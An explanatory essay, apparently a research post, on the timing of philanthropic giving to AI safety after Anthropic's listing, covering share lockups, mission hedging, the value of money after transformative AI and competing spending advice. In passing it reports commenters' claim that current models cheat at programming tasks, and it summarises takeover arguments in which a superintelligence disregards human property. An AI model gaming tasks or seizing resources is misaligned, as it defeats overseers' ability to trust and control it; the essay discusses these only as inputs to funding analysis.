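The company matches longer-serving employees' gifts of shares three to one, and newer employees' gifts one to one. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that this money will probably go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations. The Public Benefit Fund has a much broader purpose, and its first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The $76 billion from employees and matching is therefore the part most likely to interest a safety funder, and it falls between Stein-Perlman's two figures.

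All of it is in shares, so the total moves with the market. The same shares were worth about $121 billion at the low of 25 November and about $207 billion at the price on 4 December.

The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article in the Swedish newspaper Dagens PS, points out that these promises are voluntary and can be withdrawn. Another Dagens PS article, *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, puts the company's total public-benefit commitments at about 20% of its shares. At the listing price, that would be about $300 billion, roughly twice TechCrunch's figure. The founders' promises probably account for most of the difference.

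The result of Manifund's example depends heavily on how much money other donors will bring. In the table, a donor can give $1 billion now, alongside $1 billion from others, or give $10 billion after tenfold growth. Giving now adds log(2), or 0.69, to the benefit. For AI safety, Stein-Perlman expects donors to be giving about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's staff can sell their shares freely.

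| Yearly giving by others, before and after tenfold growth | Benefit of the saved $10 billion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, then $1 trillion (Manifund) | 0.01 | Giving now, by a factor of 70 |
| $40 billion, then $400 billion (Berger) | 0.02 | Giving now, by a factor of 28 |
| $2 billion, then $20 billion (Stein-Perlman) | 0.41 | Giving now, by a factor of 1.7 |
| $1 billion, with no new money and no growth | 2.40 | Saving, by a factor of 3.5 |

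The first two rows count giving to every cause, so they overstate the competition a safety funder will face. The third row is closer to a safety funder's situation, and in it the advantage of giving now is small enough for other considerations to outweigh it. The last row might describe a cause that AI donors ignore, where a funder could gain from investing in AI.

### When can Anthropic's staff sell?

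Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares only in stages. The table combines the rules reported in Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

| Date | What people may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees: 10% of their shares |
| 15 December 2026 | Next scheduled release, of about 300 million shares |
| After the first quarterly results | Employees: another 35% of their shares |
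| By mid-May 2027 | Founders: up to 29% of the shares under restriction |
| By mid-November 2027 | Founders: the rest |

After the first two opportunities to sell, most employees have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Staff could sell only small amounts of shares before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 company buyback that was open to people with at least two years' service and limited each of them to $2 million.

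Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing itself, according to Novaknown. Together they received almost $2 billion, about twice what safety nonprofits spend in a year, but outsiders don't know how much of it they will give away or when. Employees may also keep their shares once they can sell them, or put them in charitable accounts that pay out later.

Most of the new giving will therefore probably begin in 2027 at the earliest. Stein-Perlman expected safety funding to double by about six months after the listing, or sooner if other funders speed up in anticipation. If he is right, an extra dollar will do roughly half as much good by then, and a funder who waits will need to double its savings in six months, a return of 300% a year, to break even. This reason to spend early no longer applies once the new money has arrived.

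### Holding assets that pay off when AI advances fast

A funder might want AI shares even if they return no more on average than other investments. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a charitable endowment can have good reason to invest in companies it objects to, because they tend to do well when the problem it works on gets worse. A climate foundation that held oil shares, for example, would have more money in years when oil companies were booming. People call this mission hedging. Dickens uses the broader term mission-correlated investing, which covers any asset that pays more when the donor's money can do more good.

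Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or to stall. AI shares rise to 1.8 times their starting value if it advances fast and fall to 0.2 times if it stalls, so their average return is zero. Cash keeps its value in either case.

| Good done by each dollar | Value of $1 held in cash | Value of $1 held in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 if AI advances fast, 1 if it stalls | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 if AI advances fast, 3 if it stalls | 2 | 1.2 |

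AI shares are 40% better than cash in the first row, because they deliver the money when safety work is most valuable, and 40% worse in the second. Cotra's suggestion of owning assets that rise with the price of computing is the same kind of hedge.

Rapid AI progress makes safety more urgent, which would put safety funders in the first row if there were no other donors. But if all the other safety money is in AI shares, the total is nine times as large when AI advances fast as when it stalls. Even if the problem then matters three times as much, each dollar does only a third as much good under logarithmic returns, which puts safety funders in the second row. The field as a whole already has an enormous bet on AI companies, and a donor who buys more AI shares adds to it. A donor with money in other assets could keep organisations going if AI shares collapsed and the new donors disappeared,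 much as Open Philanthropy did after FTX failed.

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects MacAskill's plan partly because investing in AI, if anything, makes the problem worse. How much worse depends on what the funder buys. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money, although the extra demand may raise the share price slightly and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Buying new shares pays for AI development directly. Anthropic's listing and a private share sale alongside it raised $107 billion, partly to pay for computing. All but about $2 billion of that came from new shares.

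A single funder's effect is still likely to be small. A $100 million purchase is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's value at listing, and other investors wanted several times more shares than the company offered, so someone else would almost certainly have bought the funder's shares. The effect on the funder's own judgement may be a bigger worry. A foundation with most of its money in AI companies would lose a great deal if governments slowed AI development, a policy its grantees might recommend.

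## What will money be worth after transformative AI?

A funder who saves for too long may still have the money after the transition, when it could be worthless, unnecessary or give its owner more power than ever. People who disagree about whether money will matter after AGI are often measuring different things: what a dollar buys, how much its owner still needs, and what share of the world's resources it commands.

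A donor's purchasing power and share of the world's wealth can move in opposite directions. Suppose a donor has $10 million when the world's assets are worth $500 trillion. During the transition, the donor's money grows a hundredfold after inflation and everyone else's grows a thousandfold. The donor can now buy a hundred times as much, but their share of the world's assets has fallen from 20 parts per billion to 2. They are better able to buy medicine for poor people, if anyone still needs it, but less able to outbid others for land or political influence.

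People who say that money won't matter after AGI usually mean that saving it to spend then is a bad strategy. That could be true even if a dollar keeps all its buying power, because the same dollar might have done more good if spent earlier. Few of them mean that nobody will use money. Unless one AI system plans the whole economy, there will be many buyers and sellers, and prices are a convenient way to divide up whatever is still limited.

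### When old money is worth nothing

Saved money is worthless if humanity loses control of AI and the AI systems ignore what people own. *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) criticises investors and writers who expect to trade their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. It asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The superintelligence can keep the universe or hand it to its less capable makers, who might later replace the AI.

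Trade may not protect human owners either. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagines a superintelligence that captures all the Sun's energy. Leaving enough sunlight for Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of that energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would refuse, and offering him an Oreo in return wouldn't help, because he can buy cookies for less elsewhere. If AI systems can make everything more cheaply than people can, people will have little to sell except what they already own, and a superintelligence could take that.

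Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in a comment on *On Owning Galaxies* that property could survive transformative AI. He expects AI companies' written guidelines for their models to keep requiring them to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. If the models do this, the new economy will grow out of the old one and money could remain valuable. A chief executive who wanted AI systems to obey only him would have to replace the company's alignment team and retrain every important model without anyone reporting it. Alexander also thinks a communist revolution would be as hard to stage as ever, and nobody would have much time to try.

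Other commenters reply that today's models cheat at programming tasks, so they evidently haven't adopted the rules they are supposed to follow. One adds that even if a chief executive couldn't deceive the company, the company could still deceive everyone else. The post's author argues that these documents suit chatbots and contain little that would restrain a system able to take over. Alexander accepts that no current alignment method is fully reliable and claims only that if people survive, this may be the method that worked. His defence therefore doesn't address what savings would be worth in the futures that AI safety funders most want to prevent.

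Money can lose its value even if people stay in charge. A war could destroy it, a government could confiscate it, or the people who control AI could give resources to their friends. Money could also still buy plenty of goods but much less influence. This happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander cites, in which a small Oversight Committee controls the most powerful systems. One reader concluded that this committee had replaced shareholders as the ruling class, much as industrialists once replaced aristocrats. Alexander answers that billionaires in the scenario become trillionaires, though even the richest rank below the people who control the AI.

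*Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a historical reason to expect property rights to last. Karl Marx predicted a crisis because he saw real forces holding down wages and concentrating capital and power. The paper argues that he was wrong because liberal institutions steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. Wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. But those countries needed their workers, who staffed the factories and armies and could go on strike. If machines do that work, liberal institutions will lose one of their main supports.

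### When there is little left to buy

If the transition goes well, many goods could become so cheap that people hardly need money. Someone who moves from a nice house to a cheap flat to save money gives up comfort today for extra wealth that might barely improve their life later, even if it let them own a whole planet instead of half of one.

Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* claims that wealth at the transition decides everything only in a narrow range of futures between annihilation and abundance. Scott Alexander compares people who spend the years before the transition getting rich to someone who had the privilege of living in classical Athens and tried to become its richest olive merchant.

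However, abundance has limits. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, and that the resources of the reachable universe will eventually run out. Some goods on Earth would stay scarce too, such as Manhattan penthouses and services that people want other people to provide.

Wealth might also buy a longer life. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* accepts that extra luxury soon stops mattering, but argues that a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy as one. Negentropy is roughly the usable energy that life and computing consume, so it limits how many years of experience an owner can have. If lifespan depends on wealth, the owner of a planet might live almost twice as long as the owner of half a planet. A government that guaranteed everyone the same lifespan would remove this reason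 to save.

Abundance can eliminate the problem a charity was set up to solve. Once malaria is gone, for example, money saved for malaria nets can no longer serve its purpose, however much it has grown.

### When machines replace labour

The main economic argument that wealth will matter more comes from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow without limit until a war or some other shock interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to use it and extra tools add little without extra workers. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

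If robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful without extra workers. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with fixed technology,

capital income / labour income = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Accumulating capital reduces capital owners' share of income when σ is below 1 and raises it towards 100% when σ is above 1. The table shows this share in an economy where owners start with a third of all income.

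| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which suggests capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Capital owners' share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests labour was the scarce input. Trammell and Patel expect this to change once machines are plentiful and can make every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work and even earn high wages, but production would no longer depend on them.

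Ownership is already much more unequal than income. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. With full automation, people without capital could no longer catch up by saving wages, nor could poor countries by putting their workers to better use. The rich might also keep earning higher returns, because many fast-growing companies accept money only from large private investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

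Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two equally rich foundations earn 30% a year, but after spending, one grows 25% a year and the other 10%. After twenty years, the first has about 13 times as much money. Trammell and Patel therefore expect a rising share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

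This argument extends Trammell's older case for patient philanthropy to a world with much higher returns. The largest shares of wealth there go to people who start rich, save most of their income, take enough risk to grow their wealth without losing it all, and bind their heirs to do the same. Trammell and Patel offer this as advice for people who care about their share of total wealth, not the absolute size of their budget.

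Another argument is that money will buy results it can't buy today. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. Rich buyers struggle to recognise the best people, and many of those people won't work just for money. AI labour could remove both obstacles, including for a funder hiring researchers.

People without money would lose the influence they have because their work is needed. Strikes would no longer threaten employers, and governments would have less reason to invest in education or keep their citizens content. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that compares the result to feudalism, because people's importance would depend on what they or their families did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI.

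The gain to an existing fund is smaller than this suggests. If capital's share of income rises from a third to 100%, a fund that keeps the same fraction of the world's capital triples its share of the world's income. It gains more only if it grows faster than other people's capital, either through better investments before the transition or slower spending afterwards. The argument is more pressing for workers who own nothing, because they would lose the wages they might have saved from.

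### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of the conditions that have to hold for today's investors to end up owning galaxies. Humanity has to thrive, people have to remain the main owners of capital, and they have to invest sensibly even though AI systems outthink them. Governments must not redistribute much, and everyone must respect property claims of any size forever. If each condition had an independent 80% chance, all five would hold about a third of the time. The combined chance could be higher because the conditions aren't independent, since people who keep control of AI are also more likely to keep their property.

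A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because rapid technological change creates new forms of capital that an index fund may not capture, and AI systems would know more than people about which ones will succeed. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone can buy the best AI investment advice their budget allows. Such advice would make up for poor human judgement, but the adviser or its owner could still take much of the profit.

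Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is the only way to contain inequality. He finds that the debate mixes up several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much investors' returns differ. Wear alone can greatly reduce returns. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, a chip that earns its owner 40% of its value in a year would have a net return of only 10%. Owners could therefore receive most of the economy's income, before subtracting these losses, while their wealth grew fairly slowly.

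Governments might also intervene. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody will need high pay to motivate hard work. But capital can move abroad. If an investor holds equal amounts in two countries and one raises its taxes, the investor can put all new money into the other. The holdings there would double in around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at 100%. The tax would therefore need international agreement. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must. Either policy would stop a patient funder's wealth from growing faster than everyone else's.

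It is unclear whether voters would keep enough power to demand this. Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production could still have influence because many of them could do serious damage, for instance with biological weapons. The same commenter replies that such weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A state that feared attacks by its citizens would also have a reason to want fewer citizens.

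The economic mechanism is convincing if machines can replace nearly all labour. It explains why capital owners as a group would receive most of the income, but not why today's owners would keep their capital. Whether they would depends on politics and on who controls AI, and the history of capital and wages gives little information about either.

### Personal and altruistic spending

Personal needs are limited, except perhaps the need for a longer life, but some altruistic aims are not. A donor who wants as many happy lives as possible would have as much use for a second planet as for the first, and even a billionaire's fortune is tiny compared with the world's wealth. The value of money to such a donor depends on the share of resources it can buy.

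The same donor also has better uses for money before AGI than someone saving for a comfortable life. AI safety nonprofits spend only about $1 billion a year, so a donor can add noticeably to the total. For example, a donor who wants future beings to have certain rights can press AI companies now to build those rights into their systems' rules, while few others are trying. Money kept until after AGI competes with everyone else's savings, which are nearly all the world's wealth. People who say that money does the most good before AGI rely mainly on this contrast.

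The contrast exaggerates the later competition, because most owners want other things. People give only a small part of their income to charity, and very little of that goes to the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about Earth might readily trade a claim to a remote galaxy for a little more of Earth. A donor who values all places equally could then acquire far more resources than a division in proportion to wealth would give them. But this works only if people with different aims can make such trades and expect others to honour them.

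### What would research still need?

Safety research is the extreme case, because money saved for it could become almost useless. Once people can reliably control AI, more research on how to control it adds little, and if they have lost control, nobody can use the results. But each new generation of AI systems may bring new dangers for decades, and safety research would stay useful during that time. A safety funder should therefore ask when the last serious risk will be settled, which could be well after the first transformative systems arrive.

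Other research could go on for longer but might not need donors, since a much richer world would probably pay for medicine and physics anyway. Research on moral questions has fewer obvious sponsors. People who control vast resources will need to decide what makes a life good and what they owe to AI systems, and their mistakes could affect enormous numbers of beings.

Even so, each discovery needs funding only once. Research would absorb resources on a cosmic scale only if answers kept improving with more computing. For example, if research using a tenth of the universe's resources doubled the value of the rest, total value would rise by 80%. Plausible questions like that are hard to think of, since most searches give smaller and smaller improvements.

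*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who care equally about all times should try to prevent extinction and also to improve the values, institutions and distributions of power that might become permanent in the coming century. This gives donors reasons to spend even if they expect AI systems to remain under human control, and to spend before these things become permanent. For example, research on how to design a constitution for an AI-run economy is worth much less after someone has adopted one that nobody can change.

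Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, discusses spending during the intelligence explosion and after superintelligence. The later spending depends on property rights surviving the whole transition, but buying AI research labour while the risks are still unresolved requires them to last only until the purchase.

### Buying distant resources

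The most extreme proposal for using money after transformative AI is to buy parts of space. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving to buy galaxies, and mocks him for ignoring the speed of light. Because the universe is expanding, a probe sent to the most remote galaxies it could reach could never return to Earth. An owner would have to send instructions with the probe and hope that nobody changed them.

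Galaxies could be cheap. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion are within reach. Dividing the world's $500 trillion of assets among them gives a price of $125,000 each, in money invested today. Counted by mass, they are equivalent to about 20 billion Milky Ways, or $25,000 each. The price could be much lower if few people want them. But if buyers got them for 1% of these prices, a later government might decide that the sale was unfair and reverse it.

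Stein-Perlman treats buying control of distant galaxies as a serious option for altruists if property rights persist and wealth can buy such control. He still judges it worse than giving additional money to AI safety now, even for a donor whose investments would, on average, grow a hundredfold as a share of the world's wealth. He and a collaborator hoped to publish their analysis in May 2026.

A rough calculation shows how his claim could be right. Suppose another $10 billion for AI safety would lower the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. Then $1 million given now saves, on average, one millionth of the future's value. If the donor kept that $1 million, it would be 2 billionths of the world's $500 trillion in wealth. To a donor who values resources in proportion to their amount, it would be worth the same fraction of the future if ownership survives. The rows below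 add one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the saved $1 million | Fraction of the future's value | Compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its share of the world's wealth | 2 billionths | 1/500 as good |
| Its share also grows a hundredfold | 200 billionths | A fifth as good |
| Each dollar also buys ten times the average amount of resources, through trade | 2,000 billionths | Twice as good |
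| Ownership has only a 25% chance of surviving | 500 billionths | Half as good |

The second row fits Stein-Perlman's judgement, and the third shows what could change it. The comparison depends most on how much $10 billion would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. If it reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, giving now would be worth only 100 billionths, and saving the money would be better in every row but the first. That could happen as more donors arrive and safety projects run short. Stein-Perlman says buying galaxies could become competitive if AI safety funding increases, and that altruists may have nothing else to spend money on after an intelligence explosion.

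The calculation also assumes that other owners would do no good with the same resources. If they would do half as much good with a galaxy as the donor would, buying it achieves only half as much as calculated.

### How a small chance can decide the answer

The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration. The table covers only money kept until after the transition. Its values are relative to a dollar given to AI safety today, which has a value of 1. The last two values assume, as before, that each dollar buys ten times the average amount of resources.

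| Outcome | Probability | Value of a saved dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control, or old ownership claims fail | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Goods are abundant and little is left to fund | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Ownership lasts and the fund keeps its share | 14% | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Ownership lasts and the fund's share has grown a thousandfold | 6% | 20 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100% | | About 1.21 |

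Saving has the higher expected value here, even though there is a 94% chance that the saved money ends up nearly worthless. More than 99% of that expected value comes from the 6% chance of a thousandfold gain.

The result depends heavily on the size and probability of that gain. If its probability falls to 3% and the chance of losing everything rises to 53%, the total drops to about 0.6 and the donor should give now. Halving the gain from 20 to 10 has almost the same effect. An outcome worth 20 can justify saving by itself only if its probability is above 5%, and an outcome worth 100 only if its probability is above 1%. A donor would need evidence for both the payoff and the probability, because it is always possible to imagine a payoff large enough to make up for a smaller probability.

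Large funders also have less room than small ones to increase their share of the world's wealth. A fund with $1 million could increase its share a thousandfold and still own only two millionths of the total. Berger's rough estimate of $400 billion for the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic is already 0.08% of the world's $500 trillion. If that share grew a thousandfold, the group would own 80% of the world's wealth. Other owners and governments would probably object long before then. If the group's share could grow only tenfold, the last outcome in the table would be worth 0.2 per dollar instead of 20, and the whole table would add up to less than 0.02.

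## How much are donors advised to spend now, and what do they do?

In the summer of 2026, the debate about timing turned to specific percentages. In MacAskill's draft, a large donor gives away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which had seen the draft, preferred 30–50%. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in a passage quoted by a commenter on Manifund's post, telling anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon to spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to help it go well.

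The 5% is provisional, and Manifund is the only public source for it. Forethought's page of William MacAskill's articles listed no paper on when to give as of late November 2026. His reasons are public only in outline, mostly from his conversation with Davidson.

"Budget" presumably means everything the donor has set aside for giving. For a donor with $10 billion, MacAskill's 5% is $500 million, or about $150 million a year from August 2026 to the end of 2029. Manifund's range is $3–5 billion, or roughly $0.9–1.5 billion a year. Stein-Perlman expects almost $100 billion for AI safety. If the donors who hold that money all followed MacAskill, they would spend about $1.5 billion a year, which is more than safety nonprofits spend now. If they followed Manifund, they would spend $9–15 billion a year.

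Manifund's advice is also less drastic than it sounds, because both figures are shares of today's money. A donor who starts with $10 billion, earns 15% a year and gives away $1.5 billion a year will still have about $10 billion at the end of 2029. With the same giving, the donor would have nearly $60 billion after three years if the investments doubled every year, as Stein-Perlman thinks a good investor can expect. Only Mowshowitz advises donors to spend down their funds.

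### Why the figures differ so much

Nobody in this dispute, including Mowshowitz, denies that AI investments might do very well. The disagreement is about whether the money will still be usable and how much good it will do. The next table applies the rule to one dollar, using invented inputs that resemble each position. The value of a typical project today is set to 1.

| Position | Growth | Chance still usable | Later value of a dollar | Value of a saved dollar |
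|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Manifund | 30 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Mowshowitz | 30 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

On these inputs, a donor who agrees with MacAskill should fund only projects at least twelve times as good as today's typical one. There may be a few, which is why the advice is to spend 5% rather than nothing. A donor who agrees with Manifund should fund projects until the next one is about half as good as the typical one, and a donor who agrees with Mowshowitz should continue until it is about a tenth as good. The percentages depend on how many projects meet each threshold as well as on what a saved dollar is worth, and there is hardly any data on the number of projects.

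MacAskill values later dollars highly, largely because they could buy AI research labour, though Manifund points out that AI can already do many tasks. Manifund places a low value on later dollars because other donors' AI shares will have grown just as fast.

Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time the donor spends the money, people will be dead, will already have lost, or will be winning. If they are winning, funding will be abundant and the moments when it mattered most will have passed. This argument covers the end of the transition well, but it leaves out the period when AI systems do most AI research and nobody yet knows how things will turn out, which is when MacAskill wants donors to spend. If that period lasts a year and a donor can act within weeks, the argument misses the most important case. It misses little if the period lasts a month, or if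 a few companies make the crucial decisions before outsiders know what is happening.

He allows donors to hedge across different futures and doesn't object to people saving for themselves, so "as quickly as possible" probably lets donors keep some money in reserve.

Denkenberger, the commenter who quoted him, adds that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast. Denkenberger also argues that nuclear war and pandemics become much more likely close to AGI, so the world should build up its resilience well before then. A donor who agrees has to lower their estimate of the chance that saved money will stay usable, even if AI systems behave well.

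Another difference is what the money is for. Manifund's suggestions range far beyond AI safety, and a donor who cares about many causes always has somewhere decent to give. At the Asterisk event, Berger compared the $40 billion a year that might come from AI donors with the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, which were about as large. Filling that gap would set a minimum for what the new money could achieve. Reich similarly proposed GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, as a baseline for donors who don't know what else to do. With that option, the value of another dollar stops falling once it reaches the value of a cash transfer. A donor who cares only about the outcome of the AI transition has no such minimum, so advising that donor to spend 50% by 2029 is a much stronger claim.

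Some of Manifund's ideas for spending money quickly are also doubtful. For example, it proposed buying Hampshire College, which Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, cites as one of the small, experimental institutions that are struggling to find students.

### When surviving futures differ widely in value

Carol N, who wrote Manifund's post, traces much of the gap between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to MacAskill's view that surviving futures differ enormously in value, with the best ones a narrow target. A simple formula shows what follows from that:

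value of the future = chance of survival × average value if people survive

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is 20% as good as the best one. The product is 0.16. Removing all extinction risk would raise it to 0.20. Doubling the average value of surviving futures would raise it to 0.32, a gain four times as large. If the average surviving future is instead 90% as good as the best, removing extinction risk adds 0.18, while making every surviving future perfect adds only 0.08.

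The donor's goal determines what to fund and also affects when to fund it. If the donor wants to prevent extinction, saved money comes too late in the cases that matter, when spending it now might have helped. If the donor wants to improve the futures in which people survive, early extinction wastes the money whether it is spent now or later. Research on how to govern an AI-run economy, for example, is useless if nobody survives. A 20% chance of extinction therefore reduces the value of both options by 20% and doesn't change which is better. Such a donor can think extinction fairly likely and still have no reason to hurry on that account.

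Waiting may also make it clearer what to do, and some tasks hardly exist before the intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a world in which only a small elite has superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice (Forethought). A donor can study that problem today but cannot yet pay for other people to have such advice, because no system can give it.

But one hazard still matters, the chance that somebody settles the future before the donor acts. If there is a 10% chance that a small group seizes power first, and early work might have stopped it, savings have to grow by about 11% to make up for the risk. At 60%, they have to grow 2.5-fold. That is well below the tenfold growth MacAskill and Davidson consider plausible, though the required growth is higher if early work is also more effective.

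MacAskill's own writing gives reasons to take this hazard seriously. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space among the challenges of an intelligence explosion, and argue that people cannot always leave these challenges to future AI systems. Manifund gives the example of elections, estimating spending on the 2026 US election at $20 billion and expecting the 2028 election to cost a lot more. Whoever wins in 2028 may govern during the intelligence explosion, and money released in 2030 cannot change the result. Donors who believe that the futures in which humanity survives vary widely therefore have a reason to save for tasks that need later knowledge or technology, but the contests over who will be in charge still have early deadlines.

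### Why size matters

Forethought thinks small donors have a much weaker case for waiting than large ones. This view depends on small donors having little effect on total spending. A small donor can give everything in the year when another dollar does the most good, after allowing for investment growth, while a large donor usually does better to spread its grants over time.

Suppose other people will give $1 billion to AI safety this year and $2 billion next year, roughly as Stein-Perlman expects. Suppose also that each year's benefit grows with the logarithm of the total given that year, and that the two years' benefits add up. The table compares a donor who has $10,000 with one who has $1 billion.

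| Growth of savings over the year | Share the small donor should give now | Share the large donor should give now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 200% | 0% | 33% |

At 50% growth, a dollar saved by the small donor becomes $1.50, but each of those dollars does only half as much good. The saved dollar therefore does as much good as 75 cents given now, so the donor should give it now. Under the same conditions, the large donor should still save a third, because its first few hundred million dollars already fund the best of this year's projects. The last row shows that being small isn't in itself a reason to give early, since if savings tripled, the small donor should save everything and the large one should still give a third. Small donors should give now mainly because so much other money is coming, and returns of 200% in a year are rare.

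*We need unhobbled donors* argues on practical grounds that individuals and small grantmakers should give quickly, before the new money arrives. Its author expects that money to come slowly and unevenly, and says these donors could start the neglected projects that the largest funders won't fund. The author is highly confident that donors should front-load their giving but less confident about how much. The author works on AI safety communications, policy and field-building, and so would naturally like the field to have more money soon, but the argument agrees with the table for any donor whose investments less than double in the year.

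Some AI workers already give this way. In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to match up to $250,000 in donations to FarmKind, a group that opposes factory farming. Forbes' *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa* reports that his listeners gave the full amount in less than two days and the appeal eventually raised almost $2.5 million. Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, estimates that 80–90% of the donors had never supported the cause before. Most of them worked for AI companies. He says he has raised another $40 million for such projects in 2026. People with new money can evidently give quickly when offered a specific project and a deadline. But these sums are tiny compared with the fortunes involved, so they don't show what share of their wealth these people will give.

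### Donors who may change their minds

A donor who waits must still have the same aims when the time comes to spend. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* put value drift at roughly 10% a year for individuals. At that rate, a donor has a 73% chance of keeping the same aims for three years and a 35% chance for ten. A donor who becomes thirty times richer while waiting will also acquire new advisers and perhaps heirs. Reich warns that wealth advisers present family foundations as a way to pass on family values, which may differ from the values that made the donor want to save.

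Giving the money away now is the simplest protection, and probably the best one for a small donor. For donors who want to wait, MacAskill and Davidson propose an irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. The money could stay invested, but neither the donor nor the donor's heirs could redirect it.

The drawback of handing the money to a foundation is that the donor has to rely on other people's judgement. Suppose the trustees would do only 80% as much good with each dollar as the donor would with unchanged aims, and the foundation drifts by 0.5% a year, the same essay's tentative figure for long-lived institutions. If the donor would drift by 10% a year, handing over the money is better when it will be saved for more than about two years and three months. This assumes that every change of mind is a loss. If half of the changes come from the donor learning something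 useful, the harmful drift is 5% a year and the break-even point moves to nearly five years. Many people expect transformative AI before then, and a donor who agrees with them has less to gain from handing over the money.

The constitution would be hard to write. Strict terms could leave the trustees holding money for alignment research after other people had solved the problem. Loose terms, such as an instruction to make the future go well, would expose the money to changes in the trustees' values instead of the donor's. The constitution would also have to specify who decides that the intelligence explosion has started, since trustees who can always wait another year may never spend anything.

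MacAskill has since gone further than this safeguard. In an October 2026 conversation (Forethought), he and Taylor argue that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving, and they discuss worries donors may have about this.

US law makes it hard to combine the safeguard with the 5% figure. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets every year. Without growth, that comes to 16% by the end of 2029, three times what MacAskill's draft suggests. Growth widens the gap. A $10 billion foundation whose investments doubled every year would have to pay out about $3.3 billion in its first three annual payments, which is a third of the original budget and already within Manifund's range. A donor who wants to give only 5% by 2029 would need a different legal structure or would have to hold the money personally, where value drift is most likely.

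### How fast donors actually give

The next table compares the advice with current practice. The last column covers August 2026 to the end of 2029 and assumes no investment growth.

| Giver or rule | Share given each year | Total by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy people, according to Reich | 1–1.5% | 3–5% |
| MacAskill's draft | About 1.5% | 5% |
| Legal minimum for US private foundations | 5% | 16% |
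| AI donors, as some expect | 10% | 30% |
| Manifund | 10–18% | 30–50% |
| Donor-advised funds, on average | 15–20% | 42–53% |

MacAskill's figure is close to what rich people do anyway, so it would be difficult for an outsider to tell a donor who is following his advice from one who hasn't got round to giving. Because the two differ only in what they do later, a donor who means to save for the intelligence explosion has good reason to announce in advance what would make them start spending.

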